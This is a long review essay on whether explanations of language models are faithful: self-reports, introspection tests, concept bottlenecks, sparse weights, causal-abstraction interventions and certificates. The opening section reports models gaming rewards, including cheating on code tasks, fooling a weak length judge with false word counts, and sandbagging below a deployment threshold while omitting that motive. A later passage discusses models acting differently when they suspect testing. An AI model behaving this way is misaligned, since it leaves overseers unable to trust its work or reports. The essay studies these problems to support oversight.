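*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains models to report their own failures. A model first answers a request, then writes a confession that lists what a good answer should have achieved and whether its own answer did. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and that reward doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a programming task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

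Barak and colleagues rely on honesty being the easiest way to get the reward. Unlike the other methods, theirs doesn't measure behaviour under changed inputs, and the judge doesn't need to know the truth. If the judge believes a false denial half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. They expect the judge to accept honest confessions more often than false denials because a model that cheated on purpose can point to the evidence, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

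One supporting experiment used a weak judge to train a model to write sentences of specified lengths. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The same weak judge graded the model's confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

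Training also made models more likely to admit bad behaviour on most of the other tests, but it seemed to make them less likely to do so on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. According to the prompt, OpenAI would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. Models often admitted giving wrong answers without admitting that they did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline, but the cases show that a confession can be right about what a model did and leave out why. Confessions also answer only the questions they are designed to cover. Monitors that read confessions were often worse at detecting the influence of a hint or bias than monitors that read the chain of thought.

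### Could an outsider do as well?

A model can learn to report correctly in two ways. It can learn a theory of its own behaviour, for example that it usually gives in when a professor recommends an answer. Or it can use what researchers call privileged access, which means drawing on information in its activations that someone reading the conversation wouldn't have. The objectives above reward a correct report either way.

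To test whether a model has information about itself that other models lack, researchers train two models on the same data about one of them. If Qwen and Llama both learn from examples of Qwen's behaviour and Qwen then predicts that behaviour better, it probably has information that Llama lacks. Binder and colleagues used this test in *Looking Inward* (2024) and found that models predicted their own outputs better than other models did. They pointed out that a model could do this by working out its answer internally and then reporting the requested property of that answer. Plunkett and colleagues note that we would then learn what the model is going to do, but not why.

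Later results conflict. Li and colleagues found a clear advantage for self-prediction (see the table above). Karvonen and colleagues found none with the same two models, although they trained each on nearly 24,000 examples. Their questions covered many kinds of behaviour rather than one kind of hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that models must learn a broad theory of the behaviour before any private information can help. Barez and colleagues also report a 2026 finding that models predict their own sampling temperature (which controls how random their output is) no better than they predict other models'.

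Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think that some of the apparent advantage comes from how models are built. A model given one of its own activations can interpret it directly, while another model has to learn to translate it. Li and colleagues' results for SAE features fit this explanation. Llama 3 8B described the features of its close relative Llama 3.1 8B as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself did. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse, but almost caught up on one measure once the researchers had trained a translation between the two models' activations. The explanation can't account for the result for hints, because neither model was given an activation in that test.

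Asking a model to predict targets computed from its activations doesn't force it to consult those activations either. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models read short moral scenarios and learned from examples in the prompt to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words predicted the labels just as well. When the researchers defined the labels to be unrelated to the scenarios' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label.

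Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in a strong sense. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too high could be accurate without representing its own states as such. A faithful explanation has to be correct, but it doesn't have to come from introspection. A theory learned from behaviour can also be correct, though it may fail on inputs where the model departs from its usual pattern.

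### When the labels go out of date

Another problem is that fine-tuning can change the behaviour that the labels describe. Suppose a model answers A with a hint and B without it, so the label for what would happen if the hint were removed is "my answer would change to B". If the model stops following the hint during training and answers B either way, the label becomes false, but the model is still being trained to repeat it.

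This makes Cheah and colleagues' results harder to interpret. They measured influence once, before training, and did not check how much training changed the models. They write in one place that the final scores depend on the trained model's decisions, and in another that they depend on the original model's. In the first case, some of the gain could come from decisions drifting towards the old labels, as the researchers acknowledge. In the second, a model could score well by describing how it made decisions before training.

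Researchers can limit the drift by penalising changes in behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour with the loss

$$-\log p(e \mid q) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p)$$

averaged over the training data, where $p_0$ and $p$ are the original and current models' probabilities for ordinary answers. Some drift remained, so they could ask which version of the model the reports described.

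With the penalty, the reports matched the current model better than they matched the original, although every label described the original. Where the two models differed, the reports matched the current one 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty, the reports matched the original better. The researchers also transplanted activations between prompts to test whether answers and reports depend on the same activations. The effects on answers and on reports had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, compared with 0.527 without it.

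This is some of the best evidence that training on measured behaviour can do more than teach a model to repeat its labels. When Guo and colleagues made some of the labels false at random, the effect appeared if at least 70% still matched the model's current behaviour and disappeared at 60% or below. Yet the effect survived, with less accurate reports, when they used labels describing Llama, which matched Qwen's on only 53% of the questions. It isn't clear why these labels worked when randomly altered labels with a 60% match did not. The researchers also varied the speed of training and found evidence that agreement between labels and behaviour isn't the whole explanation.

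Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty in a preliminary experiment. It kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but didn't improve its predictions. The penalty could still be useful, because developers could add this training at the end while barely altering the finished model's behaviour, and wouldn't have to measure that behaviour again.

### When agreement is good enough

Many uses of explanations don't require an account of a model's inner workings. A programmer who learns that the parameter names caused Gemma's mistake can rename the parameters. If a model's reports keep matching the effects of changing factors it was never trained on, people have good reason to rely on those reports for such purposes, whether or not the model reads its own state.

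There is some evidence of this beyond Plunkett and colleagues' new characters. Guo and colleagues taught Qwen answers to nonsense questions about invented things, but gave it explanation training only on ordinary questions. Its reports on how a hint affected its nonsense answers were right 90.5% of the time, and 79.8% of the time for new nonsense questions. A model that had the same explanation training but had never seen the nonsense questions predicted these effects only at chance level.

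Karvonen and colleagues tested a much wider range of behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether particular edits to a prompt would change their responses. Both models' predictions improved on behaviour from a new source and on planted hints, neither of which was in the training data. On the varied behaviour, they predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation and had no such training.

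The benefit was much less certain when the models had to explain their decisions in their own words. Karvonen and colleagues gave these explanations to other models, which used them to predict the effects of edits. Weaker models predicted better with the explanations, but stronger ones predicted worse, because the explanations confidently described specific effects that were often wrong. A model that can correctly answer yes or no to a proposed cause may therefore still be unable to find the cause itself.

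These tests also cover only causes that researchers can check by editing a prompt, and anyone who can make that edit doesn't need the model's report. Reports would be most valuable when no edit can check the cause, for example in finding out whether a model acted differently because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues treat success on checkable cases as indirect evidence about these harder ones, but warn that the two may differ in important ways.

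## Building the explanation into the model

A model's report about itself can be wrong because the model doesn't need the report to produce its answer. Developers can change this by making the explanation a stage of the computation. One part of the model turns the input $x$ into an explanation $e(x)$, and another part, $g$, computes the answer from the explanation alone:

$$y = g(e(x))$$

This is the strongest version of the argument from the objective, because it relies on the design as well as the score. However training goes, two inputs with the same explanation get the same answer. The explanation can't misdescribe some separate process that produced the answer, because there isn't one. (Training answers to pass through reasoning text, by contrast, only discourages the direct route from prompt to answer.)

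Madsen and colleagues make this case for language models. Besides their objection that ordinary training is "indifferent" to whether explanations will be valid, they point out that two runs can produce equally accurate models that work differently inside. Even a correct explanation would then describe only one of them. Their alternative is to fix the concepts before training and make every run use them. They call a model inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions:

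| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The quantities in the explanation take part in computing the output |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention to within a set error |
| Validity | Training covered the altered states that such interventions create |
| Interpretation | The human description of each quantity is accurate |
| Coverage | The quantities account for at least a set share of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder |

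A design can secure nativeness by itself. Older models of this kind show how much harder it is to secure interpretation.

### Picking words, then predicting

In a select-then-predict model, a selector picks words from a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained the two parts separately. They trained one BERT model on full texts and used its attention weights or gradients to score each word's importance. They then kept the top 10 to 30% of words and trained a second BERT model to classify the texts from these. The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the first model, because the explanation is only about the second model.

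On film reviews, the second model scored 0.94 out of 1 with 30% of the words, compared with 0.95 for a model that read everything. The gap was wider on single sentences from reviews, where the second model scored 0.81 with 20% of the words and the full-text model scored 0.90. Jain and colleagues call the method faithful by construction, which is correct in the sense that the classifier reads only the selected words. They acknowledge that the method doesn't explain why the selector picked those words or how the classifier uses them.

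Both gaps become serious when the selector and predictor train together. The usual objective rewards accuracy and charges for each selected word:

$$\log p(y \mid \text{selected words}) - \lambda \times (\text{number of selected words})$$

Suppose every review contains both "the" and "a". The selector, which reads the whole review, could keep "the" for positive reviews and "a" for negative ones:

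| Review | Label | Words that carry the meaning | Words under the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was a joy | Positive | joy | the |
| The film was a bore | Negative | bore | a |
| The film was not a bad one | Positive | not, bad | the |

The predictor learns to treat "the" as a code for positive and always predicts correctly, but the reader learns nothing about the review. On the third review, the code uses one word instead of the two needed to convey the meaning, so the objective favours the code. The explanation is faithful in a narrow sense, since the predictor did base its answer on "the".

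Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that this is a general problem. If the input determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes, the best solution under such an objective selects at most one feature per input. They also trained an existing method, L2X, to pick a single pixel from each 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit. Its predictor classified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, because the position of the pixel revealed the digit.

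Jethani and colleagues exposed the code by training a separate predictor on randomly chosen pixels, so that the choice of pixels carried no information about the digit. Given L2X's selections, this predictor was right only 11.4% of the time, close to chance for ten digits. A new predictor trained on L2X's own selections would not have revealed the problem, because it could have learned the code too. They then trained a selector to work with an independent predictor from the start. Accuracy was 93.8% with that predictor and 86.7% with the separate one used for testing. This remedy resembles Dingeto's use of a replacement partner that had never seen the explaining network's text.

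A jointly trained selector can also leave out a feature that matters for every input. Jethani and colleagues imagine a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, the best evidence is a heart scan. If it is normal, a chest X-ray might be more useful. The selector can use the troponin level to choose the relevant image, then pass on only that image, leaving out troponin. On artificial data with this structure, jointly trained methods selected the deciding feature in 24 to 62% of cases, while the independent version always did.

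Training the selector and classifier separately, as Jain and colleagues did, removes the incentive to invent a code. But the classifier still learns from the selector's choices and can pick up any pattern in them. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) tried to predict such models' decisions from only the positions of the selected words. For Jain and colleagues' method, the predictions were right 54% of the time on film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and 35% on news topics, where guessing gives 25%. For an earlier, jointly trained method, they were right 69% of the time on film reviews and 41% on news topics. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that the classifiers could be using the positions, but these results don't prove that they do.

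The selected words can look sensible and still hide the real reason for a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a reviewer who found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. A selector could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran" and then pass on "disappointed". The predictor would reach the same verdict from this reasonable-looking word, and the reader would not see the prejudice. The design guarantees that the predictor used "disappointed", but it does not show why the selector chose that word.

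### Concepts that carry more than their names

A concept bottleneck model scores an input for named concepts, such as "young", and predicts the label from the scores. People read a score as the probability that the concept is present, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that it can also encode other information. Researchers call this leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that classifies people as male or female encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

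Simple arithmetic shows why training can favour this. Suppose "young" is the only concept and there are two photographs of young people, a man in a team shirt and a woman. Joint training minimises the label loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss, using the standard loss for classifiers. If both photographs get a score near 1, the concept loss is zero, but the label predictor can't tell them apart and has to guess. If the scores differ slightly, a predictor that reacts sharply enough can get both labels right:

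| Scores for "young" | Concept loss | Label loss | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both near 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.16 | about 0 | 0.16 | 1.64 |
| 0.98 and 0.99 | 0.02 | about 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The concept is correct in every row, since both people are young. Raising $\lambda$ only makes the hidden signal smaller. Leakage is also hard to notice because it doesn't hurt the model's performance.

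One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before predicting the label. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this design an ad hoc bottleneck. Rounding reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. For example, a model with many concepts could pass information to the label predictor by getting an irrelevant concept wrong on certain inputs. Another remedy is independent training, which *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes as training the label predictor on the true concept labels. Because the predictor sees only 0s and 1s during training, it cannot learn to use the difference between scores such as 0.98 and 0.99.

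Leakage scores, such as those in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), help detect the problem, but a low score does not show that a model predicts the label from its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the label than the true concepts do. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and one alternative scored 0.002. The alternative predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts do not need to carry extra information about the label.

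Other designs keep the concepts but add a direct route from input to output that bypasses them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that blocking such a route can substantially reduce accuracy, because the named concepts often leave out information the task requires. When the route is open, the output no longer depends on the explanation alone.

### A language model with named concepts

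Madsen and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They used other language models to tag millions of documents, grouped the tags into more than 33,000 named concepts, and trained an annotator to label the training text with them. Steerling's last activation, $h$, then passes through a concept module that splits it into three parts:

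$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a weighted sum of directions for unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The model learns the unnamed concepts itself, and there are three times as many of them as named ones. The score for each possible next token is a linear function of $h$, so it splits exactly into contributions from these three terms.

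The exactness doesn't show that the concepts are good, because the remainder is defined as whatever they leave out. The parts would add up even if the concepts were useless, just as error terms make any corrected replacement model match its original. To make the model rely on the concepts, Madsen and colleagues randomly drop the remainder during training, which trains the model to work without it. Removing the remainder permanently would have created a true bottleneck, but doing so reduced capability too much in smaller trials, so they kept it.

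By the researchers' measure, concepts account for 89% of the score in the final model, but that figure includes unnamed concepts. For example, if named concepts contributed 3 points to a token's score, unnamed concepts 6 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 90%, even though named concepts contributed only 30%.

It is also uncertain how well the concepts' names fit. A language model compared each name with the words its concept's direction promotes and gave an average rating of 3.81 out of 5. This comparison could miss leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The split would correctly report that concept's effect, but under an incomplete name. To limit leakage, they often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct ones early in training. They later phased out this protection so that the model would learn to work with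 its own predictions. None of their four interpretability metrics measures leakage directly.

An early test of steering shows that building an explanation into a model doesn't guarantee that it is valid. Madsen and colleagues added concept directions to the model's activations before it was trained to respond to interventions. The chosen concept showed up more strongly in the text than when they described it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. They blame the lack of such interventions in training. Adding them later, along with other changes, raised the concept score to 1.25 and the writing score to 1.06.

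They took more care over validity when measuring the influence of input words. Steerling learns by filling in masked tokens, so its training includes inputs where a mask stands for a missing word. But their method adds up the model's responses along a path of mixtures between the mask and the word, and the model was trained only on the two ends of that path.

The module also explains only the last step of the model's computation. It comes after all the transformer layers and contains about 4% of the model's parameters. For the earlier prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it might show that a Texas concept favoured "Austin", but not how the model got from Dallas to Texas. Madsen and colleagues say they guarantee answers to specific questions about the output and don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

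Building concepts into the model appears to reduce its capability only modestly. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. That comparison can't separate the effect of the concepts from that of the computing power. Better evidence comes from smaller models, whose performance improved with scale at similar rates whether they were trained with or without the concept module.

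### Making the weights sparse

Developers can also simplify the connections inside a model instead of adding named concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

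For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In this circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

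This training does not reward correct explanations. Researchers still have to name the parts, and they search for circuits using a separate objective that rewards low error and small size. A small circuit can score well on that objective while leaving out part of the mechanism, as in the network with two redundant units. Gao and colleagues therefore also removed only the circuit and found that performance dropped sharply. In the two-unit network, this check would have shown that the explanation "A alone" was incomplete, because B would have kept the output correct after A was removed.

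Stronger evidence came from a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. This happened even in the complete model, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused an error, as the circuit implied.

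The benefit also seems to extend to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of a researcher's work, and even the bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Concepts in harder tasks were often still spread over several nodes. The researchers also say fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

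The researchers have tried to apply the method to existing models by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, along with links that translate between their activations. The objective includes runs that switch from one model to the other partway through, much like Hu and colleagues' bridging loss. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make it end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. Used this way, the sparse model is another replacement model, and its circuits are only hypotheses about the ordinary one.

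## What evidence would establish faithfulness

An explanation from a trained tool is a hypothesis about the original model, like a circuit that researchers find in a stand-in model. A good training score is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but establishing it requires evidence that training didn't use. Each premise of the argument that the objective guarantees faithfulness needs its own kind of test.

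### A test for each premise

To check that training reached a good score, researchers should report the error that remains after training and how it affects the model's behaviour. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced the activations at one layer of Llama 3 8B with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstructions and let the rest of the model run as usual. The intact model had a loss of 5.3 bits, and guessing evenly among all tokens would give a loss of 17.0 bits.

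| Layer with the SAE | Same next token as the intact model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.7 |
| 12 | 14.7% | 12.1 |
| 20 | 36.2% | 8.7 |
| 30 | 67.0% | 6.2 |

With the SAE at layer 4, the model was hardly better than guessing. Part of the damage may come from the test, which allowed only 64 active features per token even for SAEs trained under a different rule. But the researchers also found that the rest of the model amplified errors from early layers much more than errors from late ones. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer made much less difference. The size of a reconstruction error is therefore a poor predictor of how much it harms the model's performance.

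Checking that the score measures the intended property requires scoring the explanations with an evaluator that was not trained alongside the explainer. Dingeto exposed codes this way using a replacement partner, and Jethani and colleagues did so using a separate predictor.

The explanation also has to hold on the inputs where people will use it. Lee and colleagues describe an SAE feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that didn't carry over to ordinary web text. An average over typical inputs can hide such failures, so *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes finding the set of inputs on which an explanation holds exactly, instead of reporting one overall score. Formal bounds like Ladner and Althoff's cover even the worst case within a small region of activations.

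To test whether the property an objective trains for amounts to faithfulness, researchers need a rival explanation that scores equally well and an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. For a model's reports about itself, the rival is often that an outside model could have given the same report. For claims about mechanisms, rival explanations usually predict the same behavior on all ordinary inputs, so the experiment has to intervene on the model's internals.

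### Predictions stated in advance

An intervention in the original model is stronger evidence than any training score, because training never rewarded the tool for predicting the intervention's result. If researchers write down their prediction first, it can also fail. For example, Gao and colleagues predicted a mistake with brackets in very long lists that few people would have expected without the explanation.

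Unless researchers record a prediction first, they can try many interventions and report the one that works. To prevent this, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes that researchers start by fixing the inputs, the interventions and the score that the claim is about. These choices can greatly change which claim the results support. Asiaee made matching internal swaps in a small image classifier and a compressed version of it. The two models gave the same answer 98% of the time when each swap changed about a tenth of the units, but only 56% of the time when it changed half of them.

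Asiaee's confidence intervals stay valid even if researchers watch the results come in and stop early. Researchers can also concentrate on suspected failures if they reweight the results. If one kind of intervention makes up 1% of the intended tests but 20% of the tests they run, each of its results gets a weight of one twentieth. Researchers who pick the best of 100 circuits need a stricter threshold than those who test only one. These methods make the estimate reliable, but Asiaee points out that they don't establish that the score captures the mechanism.

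### Swapping an intermediate value

Causal abstraction is a systematic way to turn an explanation into predictions about interventions. Researchers write the explanation as a small algorithm with named intermediate values, and specify which part of the network holds each value. They then run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copy the part that holds one value from the source run into the base run. This is called an interchange intervention. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives the predicted output. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs for which

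$$N_{s \to b} = A_{s \to b}$$

where $N_{s \to b}$ is the network's output on base $b$ after a swap from source $s$, and $A_{s \to b}$ is the algorithm's. If they match for every pair and every intermediate value, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

A swap can separate the two methods of computing $2a + 3b$ described earlier, which no test of outputs could tell apart. Suppose that $a$ always equals $b$ in the data, and that researchers find a part of the model that holds 2 when both inputs are 1, and 6 when both are 3. This number might be $2a$, to which the model then adds $3b$. Or it might be $a + b$, which the model doubles before adding $b$. A probe can't separate these accounts, because $2a$ and $a + b$ are equal throughout the data. Copying the 6 into the run where both inputs are 1 does separate them:

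| What the model does with the number | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Adds 3b | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| Doubles it and adds b | 12 + 1 = 13 |
| Nothing | 5 |

### How a false explanation can pass

Real activations rarely hold a value in a single coordinate. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, which converts the activation into new coordinates so that they can swap one coordinate and convert the result back. They train the map so that the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. A high score therefore leaves open whether the explanation is faithful, as any other training score would, even though the swaps take place in the original model.

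*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few conditions, every algorithm fits every network perfectly if the map can be any reversible function. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must preserve enough information to identify the input, and must be able to lead to any output. The algorithm's steps must fit the order of the layers, and the network must solve the task. Roughly speaking, the map can then recover the inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an activation that produces it.

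In practice, the last condition wasn't necessary. In the researchers' task, one of two people in a story gives something away, and the model has to name the other. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on swaps in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Like Hewitt and Liang's largest probe, the maps had learned much of the task themselves. They did badly on names missing from their training data, so testing on new cases can expose some of these false matches.

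Linear maps followed the model's real ability more closely, but they can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear map can join two unrelated directions. Suppose a model holds a number $g$, which is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and no later part of the model uses it. Another number, $n$, makes the verb singular at −1 and plural at 1. The map can use $g$ and $n - g$ as its coordinates. If we change $g$ from −1 to 1 and hold $n - g$ fixed, $n$ has to rise by 2, and a singular verb becomes plural. The model then appears to choose verb forms by the subject's gender.

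The researchers call the result a parasite feature. They prove that linear maps can create one whenever a model has two such directions and its activations separate clearly enough along them. They also trained a map that produced the false link between gender and verb forms in Pythia-1B.

### Many circuits, one behaviour

Several explanations can pass even when nobody trains a map. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR. In that network, 85 circuits reproduced the output perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. When the researchers started from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to place them in the network that passed every swap test. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network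 on several tasks at once lowered the number but didn't make the explanation unique.

Statistical certainty about a score doesn't help establish faithfulness. Asiaee tested five circuits in GPT-2 Small, with between 3 and 13 attention heads, on the task of naming the other person. All five restored 96 to 97% of the model's normal behaviour and passed a 90% threshold with high confidence. The smaller circuits may be parts of the larger ones, so they needn't conflict, but it's unclear from the score which heads belong to the circuit.

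*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* questions whether an explanation has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different entities but make identical predictions. An explanation that isn't unique may be enough to predict or control a model, but not to learn which mechanism the model uses, and choosing the simplest candidate is unlikely to solve that problem.

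### Models with known workings

Researchers can check whether a test rejects false explanations by trying it on models whose workings they already know. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers for this purpose in *INTERPBENCH*. Nearly all carry out short programs whose steps the team assigned to particular attention heads and MLPs.

Gupta and colleagues started from interchange intervention training, an existing method that rewards a network when swaps in its assigned parts have the same effects as swaps in the intended algorithm. *CAuSE* (2025), which uses this method to explain classifiers, states that it "guarantees" matching effects. Gupta and colleagues show that even when the effects match, unassigned parts of the network can still influence the result. They describe a network of three units that should compute $3x + 2$, with only one unit assigned to the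 work. Swaps in that unit all have the intended effects, yet the other two units also affect the output. This could happen if, for example, the other two added $x$ and $-x$, which cancel out until someone changes one of them.

To prevent this, they added a term that penalises any change in the output when they swap parts outside the intended circuit. They trained each main model until it passed all swaps of both kinds on validation data. The known circuits therefore also depend on a training objective, but this objective covers the whole network, and the researchers checked the results with further interventions. Parts outside a circuit can still contribute a constant amount, or affect the output on inputs outside the task.

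The benchmark has already helped to compare tools whose relative accuracy earlier work had left unclear. On 16 of the models, a method called ACDC found the true circuits more accurately than one version of subnetwork probing. But each model performs only one task and has too few features for superposition, so a tool that works on them may still fail on a large language model.

### Checking every step

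Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that swap tests usually compare only final outputs, which leaves the intermediate steps of an explanation unchecked. They propose four conditions, which they call axioms. Testing them requires one function that translates the model's activations into the explanation's terms and another that translates back.

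| | For each step separately | For all steps up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation gives the right internal state | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| The model's answer survives if the explanation takes over | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Testing the steps separately isn't enough because errors can add up. If ten steps are each wrong on 5% of inputs, up to half of the inputs could have at least one wrong step. Researchers estimate each step's failure rate by counting failures on test inputs.

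Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with up to five variables can be true. They concluded that it tries out combinations of true and false for the variables, using 34 neurons that respond to different combinations. They compared two accounts of these neurons. In the simple account, a neuron is active if any combination on its list makes the formula true. The other account uses decision trees, in which some combinations can also make a neuron less active. These are the upper limits of the estimated failure rates:

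| | Simple account | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about at least one neuron | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Changes the model's answer | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Anyone who compared only the answers would have preferred the account that describes the neurons less accurately.

The results also depend on which internal states count as the same. One step of a well-known explanation of a modular addition model failed completely when the researchers compared rounded numbers, but passed perfectly when they treated states with the same later effects as equal. Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms a necessary minimum that may not be sufficient.

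### Certificates and proofs

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's measurements on Llama are part of a framework for certifying SAEs. It puts an upper limit on the original model's expected loss, using the model with an SAE in place:

$$R(M) \le R(\text{SAE}) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta + \text{sampling error}$$

$R(M)$ is the original model's loss, and $R(\text{SAE})$ is the loss with the SAE restricted to features that appeared in an earlier sample of text. The reconstruction causes an average gap in loss of $\epsilon$, and the largest possible gap is $\Delta$. The chance that a new text needs a feature missing from the earlier sample is $\eta$. For layer 30 and 10,000 test texts, the four terms are about 6.2, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.75 bits, which gives a limit of 7.9 bits.

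The limit holds with high probability if the test texts are independent samples from the same source as the texts the limit is meant to cover, and the model and SAE stay fixed. The loss stays finite because the model's predictions are blended with random guessing.

A certificate counts as informative if its limit is below 17.0 bits, the loss from guessing evenly among all tokens, which is a very low bar. The certificate for layer 20 meets it with enough test data, although the SAE there changes the model's top prediction for the next token almost two thirds of the time. Testing the original model directly gives a tighter limit on its loss, 5.5 bits. The certificate is useful only as a check that the SAE preserves some of what the model needs to predict text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that it doesn't cover the meaning or causal role of features. In the earlier example of birds and penguins,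 the merged dictionary rebuilds every activation perfectly, so it could get as good a certificate as the true dictionary.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) connects proofs to explanations more closely. Suppose a model has to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running it on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million, would prove how accurate it is without explaining how it works. But if the model works by attending to the largest number and copying it, a proof can check the attention for each pair of numbers and the copying for each single number, which takes only a few thousand checks.

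A proof of a model's accuracy that relies on an explanation must use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation gives a weak guarantee. A short proof of high accuracy is therefore good evidence that the explanation captures real structure in the model. But a different explanation could have an equally short proof, and the unexplained parts add up in larger models.

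### A protocol for one claim

Suppose a tool identifies a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that appears to represent an intermediate result in two-digit addition, whether the ones digits produce a carry. They do in 27 + 64, because 7 + 4 is 11, but not in 18 + 11. Before testing the feature, researchers write down what they would expect to see under this claim and under each rival explanation. One rival is that the feature represents the whole sum of the ones digits. Another is that it is a parasite feature, which combines a trace of the carry that the model doesn't use with a direction that happens to shift answers by ten.

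| Intervention | Carry | Sum of the ones digits | Parasite feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the feature from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 | 81 | 89 | 81 |
| Copy it from 18 + 25 into 27 + 64 | 91 | 93 | 91 |
| Remove it | Many answers wrong by ten | Errors in both digits | Almost no change |

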